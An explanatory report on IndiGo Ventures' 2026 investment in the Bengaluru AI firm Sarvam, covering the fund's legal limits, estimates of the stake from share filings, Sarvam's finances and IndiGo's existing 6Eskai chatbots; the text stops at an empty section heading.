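# IndiGo Ventures' Investment in Sarvam AI

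## The August 2026 investment and the companies behind it

IndiGo Ventures, the venture capital arm of India's largest airline, announced on 28 August 2026 that it had invested in Sarvam, a three-year-old Bengaluru company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models and sells products that run on them. The investment was part of Sarvam's Series B (a young company's second large sale of new shares to investors), which raised roughly $300 million and valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion. Business Standard's *IndiGo Ventures invests in AI firm Sarvam as part of Series B* (2026) reported that IndiGo Ventures did not disclose how much it invested. Neither side gave the size of the stake.

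Corporate venture capital is investment by an established company, usually through its own fund, in young companies that it does not control. IndiGo's fund is small compared with the airline. In July 2025, IndiGo announced that the fund had reached its first ₹450 crore (4.5 billion rupees, or about $47 million at the August 2026 exchange rate). The airline and Sarvam were already working together when the fund invested, so IndiGo is both Sarvam's partner and, through the fund, a part-owner.

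### What the companies announced

The joint work covers customer experience, employee productivity and airline operations, but the companies did not say what each area includes. At an airline, customer experience usually means booking, check-in, questions and complaints. Employee productivity could cover anything from finding a page in a manual to writing a shift report. Operations involves matching aircraft, crews and maintenance to the timetable each day.

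IndiGo and Sarvam plan to develop and evaluate applications in all three areas and may then extend the successful ones across the airline's network, according to Prokerala's *IndiGo Ventures invests in Sarvam AI's Series B round* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS. The companies have not published their criteria for success.

It is unclear how far the work had progressed by August. The news agency ANI, in Webindia123's *IndiGo Ventures backs sovereign AI firm Sarvam in Series B funding round* (2026), wrote that the two companies had already collaborated to deploy AI across IndiGo's network. The wording is vaguer in the press release passage used in Telangana Today's *IndiGo Ventures invests in Sarvam as part of Series B funding round* (2026), where the companies "have been working together" to improve service, help staff and simplify workflows. That could describe either a system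 in daily use or a pilot with a few dozen employees. ANI's stronger version looks like a paraphrase of the same sentence, so it is weak evidence that any Sarvam product was serving IndiGo's passengers.

Neetan Chopra, IndiGo's chief digital and information officer, called AI "a foundational capability for the aviation industry" and said the partnership gave the airline access to technology built in India for the Indian market. Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar said aviation suits business AI because it combines millions of customer interactions with complex, time-sensitive work. Kumar added that IndiGo's knowledge of the industry would help the two companies find where AI has practical value. Infrastructure Today's *IndiGo Ventures Backs Sarvam to Drive AI in Aviation* quoted Kumar as hoping to build "a stronger template for enterprise AI in India". Sarvam presumably hopes to cite IndiGo as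 a reference customer to other large companies.

The companies named no product, set no target and gave no dates. They did not say whether IndiGo pays Sarvam for the work, whether either has promised the other exclusivity, or whether the fund gets a seat on Sarvam's board. They reported no results from the projects already under way, such as the share of enquiries that an AI system settles without a human or the hours that staff save. No report of the deal describes a joint product in service. IndiGo called the investment "a long-term platform" for innovation, but attached no terms that would commit either company to anything an outsider could later check.

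News reports also disagreed about whether the deal was done. Business Standard and IANS wrote that the fund "has invested", while The Pioneer's *IndiGo to invest in Sarvam to boost AI use in aviation* (2026) reported that it "will invest". The Pioneer seems to have chosen the future tense itself, because the company statement it quotes doesn't contain "will". In the press release's opening, which Aviation & Defence Universe appears to have reproduced, IndiGo Ventures simply "announced its investment".

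On 5 August, more than three weeks before the announcement, Kanchwala (2026), in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor In $75 Million Series B*, described papers that Sarvam had filed with the Registrar of Companies, India's company registry. Sarvam's board had approved the issue of new shares for close to ₹698 crore in a Series B extension led by the American chipmaker Nvidia, and Kanchwala listed Indigo Ventures among the participants. Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA* lists the same names, but it draws on other press reports and may rest on the same filing. The filing is better evidence than any source's choice of tense, and it makes "has invested" the better reading. However, board approval does not show that the shares were paid for, and no report gives the day on which IndiGo Ventures paid. The business press had already reported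 the investment before the August announcement, which mostly added the airline's reasons for it.

### IndiGo

IndiGo had one aircraft when it made its first flight, from Delhi to Imphal via Guwahati, on 4 August 2006. Twenty years later it had more than 430 and operated nearly 2,200 flights a day, according to a company statement in ThePrint. The airline's annual results, which appear in Hospemag's *IndiGo reports FY26 revenue of ₹895,134 million amid challenging operating environment*, list 441 aircraft on 31 March 2026. Of those, 381 were single-aisle passenger jets from Airbus's A320 family and 46 were ATR turboprops for shorter routes. The network reaches 96 domestic and 45 international destinations, and ITLN's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026) puts the number of passengers since 2006 at nearly 850 million.

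IndiGo carried more than 118 million passengers in the twelve months to March 2025, or about 323,000 a day, according to a stock exchange disclosure it issued during the mass cancellations of December 2025 (IndiGo, 2025). Its parent group, InterGlobe, claims a market share of 62.7% for the airline on an undated company page, *The preferred airline*. Indian airlines customarily quote their share of domestic passengers. If this figure does the same, IndiGo carries about five of every eight people who fly within India.

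These numbers lend some support to Kumar's point about aviation. IndiGo carries 323,000 passengers a day, so a question that only one in a thousand asks reaches the airline more than 300 times daily. A tool that answers it correctly saves a lot of work, but a wrong answer misleads many people before anyone notices. The airline can also test an application on one route or at one airport and still collect a useful number of cases within days, which suits the plan to try applications before extending them.

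Willie Walsh, who once ran British Airways, became IndiGo's chief executive on 3 August 2026, two days before Kanchwala reported the share issue. The fund had almost certainly decided to invest by then, and Chopra, rather than Walsh, spoke for the airline on 28 August. It is not yet known whether Walsh will give the Sarvam projects the same priority.

### Sarvam

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in August 2023. Both had worked on India's digital public infrastructure, the state-backed systems, such as those for identity and payments, that much of the country's online life depends on. The company's core products are large language models. Engineers build such a model by training a program to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. They adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. The finished model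 can interpret a request, write an answer and send instructions to other software. Sarvam names these models after their size, so Sarvam 30B has 30 billion parameters and Sarvam 105B has 105 billion. It also makes models that transcribe speech and read documents.

Both companies emphasize "agentic" systems. An AI agent is a system built around a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose a passenger wants to move to an earlier flight. A language model alone can explain the airline's rules on changes, but an agent with access to the reservation system can find the booking, look for earlier flights with free seats, calculate the fare difference, ask the passenger to agree and then make the change. A voice agent does this in a spoken conversation, usually by telephone, so it must also convert the caller's speech to text and its own replies to speech.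 IndiGo and Sarvam have not said that they are building this particular service. The ability to act makes agents valuable to an airline, but it also makes their mistakes more serious, because a passenger who is wrongly rebooked may lose their seat, whereas a wrong explanation can be corrected in a second call.

Sarvam describes itself as a "full-stack sovereign AI company". "Full-stack" means that it builds several layers of the technology, which in Sarvam's case are the computing systems for training models, the systems for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), the models and the products that customers use. A company that supplies all the layers can tune them to work together, for instance by making a model cheap enough to answer millions of calls, but its customers also depend on it for more.

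Sovereign AI is AI that a country or an organisation can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. The Indian government has treated this as a matter of policy, and officials argue in a document from the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, that home-built AI protects India's strategic autonomy and widens access to the technology. The same document records ₹246.72 crore of financial and computing support for Sarvam, one of 12 organisations the government chose to develop Indian foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. People disagree about how much independence "sovereign" requires. Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India, but on chips from Nvidia, which is now a shareholder.

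The largest deployments that Sarvam advertises are in government and insurance. Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (June 2026) reports that the company's voice agents collected data from 17 million farmers for the Ministry of Agriculture, and that a telephone campaign for an unnamed insurer supported policy renewals for 45 million policyholders. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam's technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity scheme, and that SBI Life Insurance is introducing Sarvam's conversational product, Samvaad, for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors.

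The June post listed banking, insurance, government technology and defence as Sarvam's main fields. It did not mention airlines or IndiGo, although ten weeks later the two companies said they already had a relationship. Either the work was new in June or Sarvam did not yet think it worth advertising.

Sarvam said it was handling more than two million conversations a day at that time. If every IndiGo passenger held one conversation with a Sarvam agent on the day of travel, the airline would add about a sixth to that total, so volume is unlikely to be the obstacle, but the kind of conversation may be. In a data-collection drive or a renewal campaign, the organisation behind the call chooses the subject and can prepare for most of the replies. It has less control when a passenger rings an airline, often with a problem that depends on live information about one flight, and perhaps wanting something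 the rules do not allow. Sarvam's figures for farmers and policyholders are evidence that it can run voice systems at great scale in Indian languages, but much weaker evidence about how its agents would cope at an airline's help desk during a storm.

Sarvam is still a small business. Dhruvaraj puts its revenue at ₹45.1 crore (about $4.7 million) in the year to March 2026, up thirtyfold from ₹1.5 crore the year before. IndiGo's revenue in the year to March 2026 was nearly 2,000 times Sarvam's. Government support for Sarvam, at ₹246.72 crore, is more than five times the company's revenue for that year. Venture Intelligence reports that Sarvam made a net loss of about ₹102 crore in the year to March 2025.

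Sarvam's foreign competitors already have a huge audience in India. By May 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users there, Google's Gemini had 229 million and Anthropic's Claude had 72.3 million, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower that Dhruvaraj cites. Those are mostly people using an app, which is a different product from the telephone agent an airline might want. But the same companies also sell their models to businesses, and they have far more capital and computing power than Sarvam. Sarvam competes by specialising. It offers speech, translation and document tools across 22 Indian languages and runs its models from data centres in India. The range of languages is the most obviously useful part of that offer for an airline with 96 domestic destinations.

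## IndiGo Ventures and why an airline buys shares in a supplier

IndiGo invested in Sarvam through a fund it controls, rather than directly from the airline's accounts. The fund's legal form, spending limits and outside investors affect how much it could invest in Sarvam and how long it can keep the shares.

### How the fund works

IndiGo's board approved a partnership for venture investments in August 2023 and gave it ₹7 crore, according to AFM's *Indian Airline IndiGo Approves Incorporation of LLP for Venture Capital Investments* (2023). India's securities regulator, SEBI, registered the fund on 2 August 2024, according to IndiGo's *Report of the Board of Directors* (2025). IndiGo announced the fund in October 2024 and expected to start investing by March 2025, but missed that date by about three months. The fund reached its first close, when a fund accepts its first commitments but stays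 open for more, on 1 July 2025, with ₹450 crore of its ₹600 crore target. Business Standard still gave the ₹450 crore figure in August 2026.

The fund is legally an Alternative Investment Fund, which pools money privately from investors and invests it under a stated policy. SEBI sorts these funds into three categories. Category I covers areas the government wants to encourage, such as start-ups and infrastructure, Category III includes hedge funds, and Category II, which includes IndiGo's fund, covers everything else. Most Indian funds register in Category II because it gives managers more freedom to set their own strategy, according to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides.

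A trust holds the fund's money, and a separate partnership manages it. The two partners are IndiGo and its wholly owned ground-handling company, Agile Airport Services, according to the *Interglobe Aviation Ltd Directors Report* (2026). IndiGo therefore controls the manager completely, but it did not supply all the money. The audited accounts in IndiGo's *Outcome of the Board Meeting* (2026) treat the fund as a "controlled trust" and show that unnamed investors outside the group paid ₹17.7 crore for units in the year to March 2026.

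The accounts don't show what share of the fund outsiders own. Their ₹17.7 crore is about 4% of the ₹450 crore promised to the fund, but investors in such funds usually pay what they promise in stages. If the fund had collected only a quarter of the promised money by March, ₹17.7 crore would be nearly 16% of what investors had paid in. IndiGo's own contribution would be enough to work out the share, but the accounts combine it with much larger payments to the airline's aircraft-leasing subsidiary.

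Private Equity International's directory entry *IndiGo Ventures* lists Ankit Sharma as the fund's managing partner and Neetan Chopra, the airline's digital chief, as a partner. A recruitment advertisement in The Story Watch's *Venture Capital Job* mentions an investment committee that receives quarterly reports on the companies the fund has backed. Whether Chopra votes on individual deals is unclear.

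The *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Alternative Investment Funds) Regulations, 2012* bar a Category II fund such as IndiGo Ventures from putting more than 25% of its investable funds into a single company. That is ₹112.5 crore (about $12 million) on the first close of ₹450 crore, or ₹150 crore if the fund reaches its target. The true ceiling is a little lower, because investable funds exclude the estimated cost of running the fund for its whole life. The manager's income was ₹4.17 crore in the year to March 2026, presumably mostly fees from the fund. If running costs came to ₹5 crore a year for eight years, the ceiling on a ₹450 crore fund would fall to ₹102.5 crore.

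A larger investment could have been possible in two ways. The limit rises to 50% for a fund whose outside investors all pass a wealth or income test and each put in at least ₹25 crore, although IndiGo has never described its fund in those terms. SEBI also lets a fund's investors buy shares alongside it in the same unlisted company, so the airline could have added its own money, but the August announcement mentions only the fund. The fund could not have used borrowing to get around the limit, because a Category II fund may borrow only briefly, to cover temporary needs.

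The fund must also end, because Category II funds have a fixed life of at least three years. They can extend it by up to two years if investors holding two-thirds of the units by value agree. IndiGo has not announced the length of its fund's term. The fund will eventually have to sell its Sarvam shares or pass them on, so the companies' "long-term platform" will need a basis other than this shareholding.

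### The three earlier investments

IndiGo Ventures had disclosed three investments before Sarvam. It announced the first, in JEH Aerospace, in July 2025 but did not give the amount. JEH makes precision aircraft engine parts in Hyderabad, and IndiGo said it had $100 million in long-term contracts from aerospace companies. In January 2026 the fund joined a $25 million round led by Jungle Ventures for Escape Plan, which sells travel accessories. The size of IndiGo's contribution is unknown.

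The fund's other January investment went to Sarla Aviation, a Bengaluru company developing a six-passenger electric air taxi that it hopes to launch in 2028. The fund paid ₹10 crore, less than a tenth of its legal ceiling, and this is the only one of the four investments with a public price. Venture Intelligence's *Intra-city air taxi service Sarla Aviation raises Rs.10-Cr from IndiGo* reports that IndiGo bought at the same valuation as in a round led by the venture firm Accel a year earlier. The fund may have negotiated well, or Sarla may not have found anyone willing to pay more.

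Sarvam is the only one of the four that the reports describe as already working with the airline, though "supplier" may not be the exact word, since IndiGo has not said whether it pays Sarvam. It is also an odd fit for a fund that IndiGo says is for early-stage companies in aviation, aerospace and allied sectors. Sarvam's main customers are in other industries, and Series B is the latest stage that the fund says it will finance. But Sarvam's software could be useful to IndiGo's passengers now, while an engine-parts maker or an air taxi developer has little to offer them this year.

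### What shares add to a contract

A customer that owns part of a supplier hopes to see new products early and to influence what the supplier builds. IndiGo, for example, might persuade Sarvam to work on recognising booking codes that passengers read out over a bad line, which matters much less to an insurer. Shareholders may also receive regular financial reports, which would give the airline some warning if a loss-making supplier ran short of cash. These benefits depend on the undisclosed terms of the investment, because a small shareholder has no general right to direct a company's engineers.

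If IndiGo were buying a finished product, it could probably get all of this by contract. It could pay for early access, specify how often the system may be wrong, and reserve a team of Sarvam's engineers. A contract works less well when neither side can describe the product precisely enough in advance to write the terms. It may also leave the airline unrewarded for what it teaches Sarvam. Suppose IndiGo's staff spend months showing Sarvam how rebooking works, and Sarvam then sells the result to hotels and other airlines. As a shareholder, IndiGo would get part of the profit, whereas an ordinary customer would have to negotiate a discount or a royalty before anyone knew what the knowledge was worth.

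But the sums are small for an airline of IndiGo's size. If the fund invested the full ₹112.5 crore and Sarvam's value then tripled, with no new shares to dilute the holding, the gain would be ₹225 crore. IndiGo's total income in the year to March 2026 was ₹89,513 crore, or about ₹245 crore a day, so even that gain would be less than the airline takes in on an average day. The financial return is a reasonable bonus, but it can't be the main reason for the deal.

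Sarvam gets cash from the deal, although the fund's money must have been a small part of the round. HCLTech, an Indian IT services company that is also developing products with Sarvam, invested $150 million, more than 12 times the fund's probable limit. Sarvam also gets a well-known customer it can show to others, and hard problems to work on. For example, a passenger may switch between Hindi and English mid-sentence while asking for a refund that depends on the fare, the reason for the cancellation and the payment method. A company that can handle such customer service calls will probably find many other kinds easier.

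The shareholding makes IndiGo a less convincing reference. Another company's purchasing manager could fairly ask whether the airline recommends Sarvam because the product is good or because its fund owns shares. Published results would be more reassuring, but the two companies were working together before the fund invested, so the shares cannot fully explain IndiGo's choice.

The investment may also lead IndiGo's own managers to renew Sarvam's contract when a competitor has a better product. This is a real concern because Chopra, the executive responsible for the airline's technology, is also a partner in the fund that gains if Sarvam does well. Money is probably the weaker influence, because the stake can matter little to the airline's finances. An executive may find it harder to replace a supplier after publicly praising it. IndiGo could reduce the risk by giving every bidder the same recorded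 calls and having people with no role in the fund score the answers. It has not said whether it has such a procedure.

Other airlines might also hesitate to buy from a company that IndiGo partly owns. They could fear that IndiGo would learn about their operations, or that Sarvam would fix IndiGo's problems first when several customers had trouble at once. A small shareholding gives IndiGo no right to see other customers' data, and contracts can bar Sarvam from sharing it. Preferential treatment is harder to rule out, but Sarvam might favour its biggest airline customer even if that customer owned no shares. SpiceJet, a smaller Indian airline, is already a Sarvam customer, and its future buying decisions will be a fair indication of how much rivals care about IndiGo's stake. The commercial risk to Sarvam looks modest, because IndiGo is larger than all its domestic rivals combined and most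 of Sarvam's business is outside aviation.

### What research and other airlines' funds suggest

Economists have studied corporate venture capital mainly in the United States. *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) compared corporate funds with independent venture firms across more than 30,000 investments. Companies backed by corporate funds were at least as likely to go public as the others, especially when their business overlapped with that of the fund's parent. But corporate funds tended to pay higher prices, and those without a clear strategic focus often stopped investing after a few deals.

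The finding about prices is probably not a problem here, since HCLTech and others had already invested at roughly the same valuation in June, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The finding about focus is more of a concern, because engine parts, travel accessories, air taxis and language models have little in common except that an airline might take an interest in them. It is also unclear whether IndiGo and Sarvam count as a close match, since the airline uses AI but does not develop language models for sale.

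Some evidence suggests that corporate investors help young companies develop. In *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (2014), Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian found that companies with corporate backing produced more patents than those with only independent backers, even though they were younger, riskier and less profitable. Corporate funds might simply pick more inventive companies, but the difference remained when the researchers matched similar companies and compared how their patenting changed over time. They suggest that corporate investors understand the technology better and tolerate failure for longer. IndiGo knows much more about airlines than about training language models, so the first explanation applies only in part. Patents are also a poor measure of whether a voice agent can rebook passengers.

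*When Does Corporate Venture Capital Investment Create Firm Value?* (Dushnitsky and Lenox, 2006) compared the market value of American public companies in the 1990s with the cost of their assets. Venture investing was associated with a higher value mainly among companies that said they were using it to find new technology. IndiGo gives a similar reason for its fund. But companies that announce such an aim may also be better managed in other ways, and IndiGo's fund, at about 0.5% of a year's income, is too small to visibly affect the airline's value.

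None of the three studies tests whether a customer that owns shares in its supplier gets better service than one that doesn't, which is what matters most for IndiGo. The closest precedent, also in customer service, is the American airline JetBlue. It set up a venture fund in 2016 that invested in Gladly, a company whose software brings a customer's calls, emails and messages into one conversation. JetBlue's service staff used the software. It is hard to say what the shares contributed, because JetBlue could have bought the software without them.

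JetBlue later sold its venture business to Sky Leasing, an aircraft-leasing company, after several years of heavy losses at the airline. A corporate fund depends on its parent company's finances and willingness to keep investing. IndiGo also lost money in the year to March 2026, when it made a loss of ₹2,394 crore after a profit of ₹7,258 crore the year before. Its fund has some protection because investors commit their money by written contract, so the airline cannot simply withdraw in a bad year, though it could decline to start a second fund.

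United and Delta have bought shares for a different purpose, to back aircraft that do not yet carry their passengers. United invested in Archer Aviation and Delta in Joby Aviation, both American developers of electric air taxis. IndiGo had a non-binding partnership with Archer that lapsed because of delays, according to Entrepreneur India's *IndiGo Acquires Stake in Sarla Aviation for INR 10 Cr* (2026). Shares would have given IndiGo a claim on Archer's eventual success, though they would not have made the aircraft arrive sooner. Such a claim is a good reason to own part of a company whose product is years away, but a weaker reason to own part of Sarvam, whose software IndiGo can try on real enquiries now and stop using if it performs badly.

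## Sarvam's Series B round and the possible size of IndiGo's stake

IndiGo Ventures has not said what it paid for its Sarvam shares, but other disclosures narrow the possible size of its stake to a fairly small range. As a listed company, HCLTech had to report its purchase to India's stock exchanges, and Sarvam had to file the terms of its August share issue with the company registry. These filings are enough to calculate the share price and the number of shares in the company.

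### How the money came in

Early in the talks, The Economic Times reported that the round would value Sarvam at about $1.2 billion, according to TelecomLive's *Sarvam AI in talks to raise $250-300 million from Nvidia, Accel, HCLTech*. That was more than ten times its 2023 valuation of around $110 million. Later in the talks, Outlook Business' *India's Sarvam AI Eyes $350 Mn Round Backed by Nvidia, Amazon* put the valuation at about $1.5 billion. The two valuations may be equivalent, since a company worth $1.2 billion before raising $300 million is worth $1.5 billion afterwards. Amazon was not among the investors Sarvam later named.

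Sarvam announced the first close of its Series B round on 15 June 2026, having raised $234 million towards a target of $300 million. VCCircle's *Sarvam AI joins unicorn club with $234 mn cheque from HCL Tech* (2026) gives the amount raised as ₹2,210 crore. HCLTech supplied nearly two-thirds of the money. The American venture firm Bessemer also invested, and existing shareholders Khosla Ventures and Peak XV put in more.

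HCLTech wants AI products to sell to its corporate clients worldwide. HCL Technologies' *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026) lists three aims: to develop language models for particular industries and clients, to take Sarvam's multilingual technology outside India, and to supply sovereign AI to governments and regulated businesses. HCLTech is therefore a sales channel for Sarvam as well as a shareholder. IndiGo, by contrast, wants tools for its own passengers and staff.

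Nvidia led the second part of the round in August, an extension of about $74 million, and paid about ₹238 crore ($25 million) for 1.66% of Sarvam. Nvidia profits when Sarvam trains bigger models because Sarvam trains them on Nvidia's chips. It uses more than 4,000 at a time, according to NVIDIA's *Global Public Sector*. Some of the investment will probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips or rented time on them. Glade Brook Capital, an investment firm, paid about ₹190 crore for 1.33%. Activate, another investor, called the deal its largest commitment to any company, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026).

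IndiGo Ventures bought its shares in the same extension. Infrastructure Today places the fund in the "latest tranche" with Nvidia, Glade Brook and Gaja Capital.

Sarvam said in June that the money would pay for training its next large model, aimed at agents, coding and cybersecurity, and for the computing power to serve more customers. In August it said the money would also fund larger research and engineering teams and new products for businesses. Better agents would help IndiGo, but coding and cybersecurity are less relevant to customer service tasks such as handling missed connections. By October Sarvam was planning to release a trillion-parameter model within six months and open an office in San Francisco, according to *Sarvam Leads Indic AI Funding with $345 Million in 2026, Tracxn Reveals* (Das, 2026).

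Tracxn, a company that collects data on start-ups, counted more money than Sarvam announced. Its report put Sarvam's 2026 fundraising at $345 million, though Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026) gives the figure as $346 million. Either amount is about 87% of the $399 million raised by all companies building AI for Indian languages. Tracxn counted two rounds of $255 million and $90 million, while other reports put them at $234 million and roughly $74 million, about $37 million less in total.

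Exchange rates cannot explain the gap. The rupee stood at about 95 to the dollar, while Tracxn's two figures imply rates of about 87 and 78. Tracxn may have found share sales that Sarvam did not publicise. Its total for 2026 is also close to the $349 million that Kanchwala gives for all of Sarvam's funding since 2023, so it may include some older money. The gap makes little difference to IndiGo's stake. If Sarvam did sell another $37 million of shares at the same price, every other holding would shrink by about a fortieth.

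Das reported that Tracxn also linked the interest in Indian models to a US export-control order of 12 June against Anthropic's models. HCLTech announced its investment three days later, too soon to have negotiated a deal of that size in response to the order. The order may still have made the August shares easier to sell.

### The price of a share

An investor's stake is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation, which is the value put on the company including the new money:

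stake = investment ÷ post-money valuation

HCLTech paid ₹1,427.25 crore for 41,421 shares, or about ₹345,000 each. The total was $150.7 million, according to Business Recorder's *India's HCLTech to buy 10.5% stake in Sarvam AI* (2026). At a valuation of $1.5 billion, that would buy 10.05% of Sarvam, but HCLTech told the stock exchanges that it was getting 10.46%.

The $1.5 billion headline valuation probably counted the whole $300 million round, although only $234 million had arrived. If $150.7 million bought 10.46%, Sarvam was worth about $1.44 billion at the first close. Adding the $66 million still to come gives about $1.51 billion, which rounds to $1.5 billion.

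HCL Technologies' filing is consistent with this explanation but can't prove it, because it does not give the total number of Sarvam shares. The August figures can be used to check it. If 41,421 shares were 10.46% of the company, there were about 396,000 shares in June. Sarvam then issued 20,251 more at ₹344,570 each, which would bring the total to about 416,250. HCLTech's stake should then have fallen to 9.95%, and the company should have been worth about ₹14,340 crore. Kanchwala reports a stake of 9.95% and a valuation of ₹14,342 crore, so the explanation holds.

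The August price was within a few rupees of the June price, so IndiGo paid no premium for investing after HCLTech and got no discount for being a customer.

IndiGo may have received a slightly different kind of share from HCLTech. HCLTech reported buying equity shares, whereas all but seven of the August shares were preference shares. In venture deals, preference shares usually entitle their owners to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold at a low price. Sarvam's exact terms are not public. If they are typical, IndiGo has some protection in such a sale, and the headline valuation is slightly too high because it is calculated as though every older share were worth as much as the newest ones.

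### How much IndiGo could own

A reasonable lower estimate for IndiGo's stake is ₹10 crore, the amount the fund paid for its stake in Sarla Aviation. The upper limit is ₹112.5 crore, the most the fund can legally invest in a single company based on the ₹450 crore raised so far. The IndiGo rows below are calculated from the August share price and share count, and neither company has confirmed them.

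| Investor and assumption | Investment (₹ crore) | Shares | Stake after August |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiGo Ventures, if it paid the same as for Sarla | 10 | about 290 | 0.07% |
| IndiGo Ventures, at the limit on ₹450 crore | 112.5 | about 3,265 | 0.78% |
| IndiGo Ventures, at the limit if the fund reaches ₹600 crore | 150 | about 4,350 | 1.05% |
| Nvidia, as reported | 238 | about 6,900 | 1.66% |
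| HCLTech, as reported | 1,427.25 | 41,421 | 9.95% |

IndiGo's stake is most likely between 0.07% and 0.78%. The lower figure is only a guide, since the fund could have invested less. The upper figure is firmer, but it would be too low if the fund qualified for a looser limit or the airline bought shares alongside it. Even then, the stake would be below 1.9%. Nvidia and Glade Brook bought about ₹428 crore of the ₹698 crore August issue, which left roughly ₹270 crore, or 1.9% of Sarvam, to be shared among IndiGo, Gaja Capital, Activate and several wealthy individuals and family trusts.

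Weak evidence suggests that the investment was well below the limit. A fund that puts a quarter of its money into one company has much less left for others, and IndiGo Ventures has said nothing to suggest that it saw Sarvam as an exceptional bet. Entrepreneur India also left the fund out when it named the main August investors. But ₹10 crore would be a very small investment in a round of this size. The best rough guess seems to be between ₹20 crore and ₹60 crore, or a stake of about 0.14% to 0.42%.

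IndiGo has almost no voting power at any of these stake sizes. Sarvam's founders together hold 38.44%, according to Venture Intelligence. That is nearly 50 times the largest stake IndiGo's fund could probably own, and it is enough to block any decision that needs three-quarters of the votes. It is not a majority, although Kanchwala calls it one.

IndiGo's stake will probably shrink. Krishnadevan (2026), in *India's Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam's Round*, called the first close a blockbuster for an Indian start-up but "a drop in the ocean" by frontier AI standards. Sarvam will need to raise more to train trillion-parameter models. If its next round gave new investors 20% of the company and IndiGo bought nothing, a holding of 0.78% would fall to 0.63%. IndiGo would lose no money if the new investors paid a higher price per share.

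### Sarvam's finances and what the valuation assumes

Sarvam's revenue rose thirtyfold in the year to March 2026, from ₹1.50 crore to ₹45.10 crore, according to the filing by HCL Technologies, though these figures are partly based on unaudited accounts. Sarvam had no revenue in the year to March 2024. The filing lists SBI Life, LIC, IDFC, Tata Capital and CRED among Sarvam's partners, nearly all of them in insurance, banking or lending.

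Inc42's company database entry *Sarvam AI* gives revenue of ₹29.1 crore for the year to March 2025, almost twenty times HCLTech's figure. From that starting point, Sarvam's revenue rose by just over half in the next year, rather than thirtyfold. Inc42 may be counting interest, since Sarvam had raised more than $40 million by then, which could earn over ₹20 crore a year in Indian bank deposits. HCLTech's figure is the better measure of sales, because a listed company is accountable to the stock exchanges for its filings and Venture Intelligence separately reports operating income of about ₹2 crore for the same year.

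Sarvam's most recent loss on record is ₹102 crore, for the year to March 2025, because the HCLTech filing gives only revenue for the following year. The Series B raised roughly ₹2,900 crore, enough to cover losses at that rate for 28 years. Sarvam will certainly spend faster, since it raised the money to train larger models, but IndiGo has little reason to fear that Sarvam will run out of cash in the next year or two.

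Investors valued Sarvam at ₹14,342 crore, about 318 times its revenue for the year to March 2026. That is a very high price for a company with such small sales, and it depends on rapid growth. As a rough calculation, suppose the investors want a return of 25% a year for five years, a modest target for a risky young company. Sarvam would then have to be worth about ₹43,800 crore in 2031. If the market valued it at ten times its revenue by then, still a generous price for a software company, it would need sales of about ₹4,380 crore, 97 times the latest figure. Revenue would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for five years, and by more if Sarvam sells new shares during that time.

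Even at a valuation of twenty times revenue, sales would still have to more than double every year.

Sarvam's thirtyfold growth in one year began from almost nothing, and a handful of contracts could account for it. Its usage figures are more encouraging. In June the company said that conversations on its voice platform had doubled in two months and that developers' requests to its models had tripled in three months. These figures don't show how much revenue has grown, however, and Sarvam has not said what it earns from a conversation. It sells itself partly on low prices, so its volume will have to grow faster than that of a company that charges more.

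Sarvam seems to recognise that selling is now the harder job. It has hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, who used to run Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam's next big bet* (2026) described turning the company's research into a sustainable global business as the bigger test. HCLTech's client list could help a lot.

Revenue from IndiGo could matter to Sarvam in the short run. If Sarvam handled one conversation a year with each of the airline's 118 million annual passengers and charged ₹5 per conversation, a price chosen only for illustration, it would earn ₹59 crore. That is more than its revenue in the year to March 2026, but only slightly more than 1% of the sales it would need by 2031. To justify what IndiGo's fund paid, Sarvam will have to win many other customers as large as IndiGo.

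## The AI systems IndiGo already runs with Microsoft and Google

Sarvam's software will have to work alongside or replace AI that IndiGo has used since 2023. The airline's assistant, 6Eskai, answers passengers on the website, in the app and on WhatsApp, and another version answers employees. Other AI agents choose which extras to offer a passenger and at what price. Microsoft and Google supply much of the technology, and both have published results from it.

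### Two versions of 6Eskai

IndiGo launched the chatbot 6Eskai on its website and app on 27 November 2023. The airline's digital team built it with Microsoft on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and IndiGo reported that the chatbot answered questions in ten languages. Passengers could use it to book flights, apply discounts, choose seats and check in, or ask for a human agent. They could also speak to it, using speech-to-text models.

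IndiGo said 6Eskai had cut its customer service agents' workload by 75% in a trial before the launch. Microsoft's *Towards new heights with customer journey* gives the same figure but only for agents who answer by chat, which is a much smaller claim because it leaves out telephone calls. Microsoft also counted 1.4 million interactions and just over 750 bookings that 6Eskai completed without human help, or about one booking for every 1,900 interactions. Either few people wanted to buy a ticket by chat, or most of those who tried needed help.

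A second version followed on WhatsApp on 20 June 2024. Riafy, an Indian software company, supplied the platform and Google supplied the language models, according to IndiGo (2024). This version accepted text and voice messages in English, Hindi and Tamil. According to Google Cloud's *IndiGo*, many people in smaller cities use WhatsApp constantly but are less inclined to download or buy through an airline's app.

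IndiGo said both versions have 1.7 trillion parameters, although they run on models from different companies. It probably copied the number from the first press release into the second, so the figure can't be used to judge what either version can do. GPT-4 is several generations old and IndiGo has probably replaced it, but neither IndiGo nor Microsoft has said which OpenAI model the website version uses now.

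### A booking by voice note

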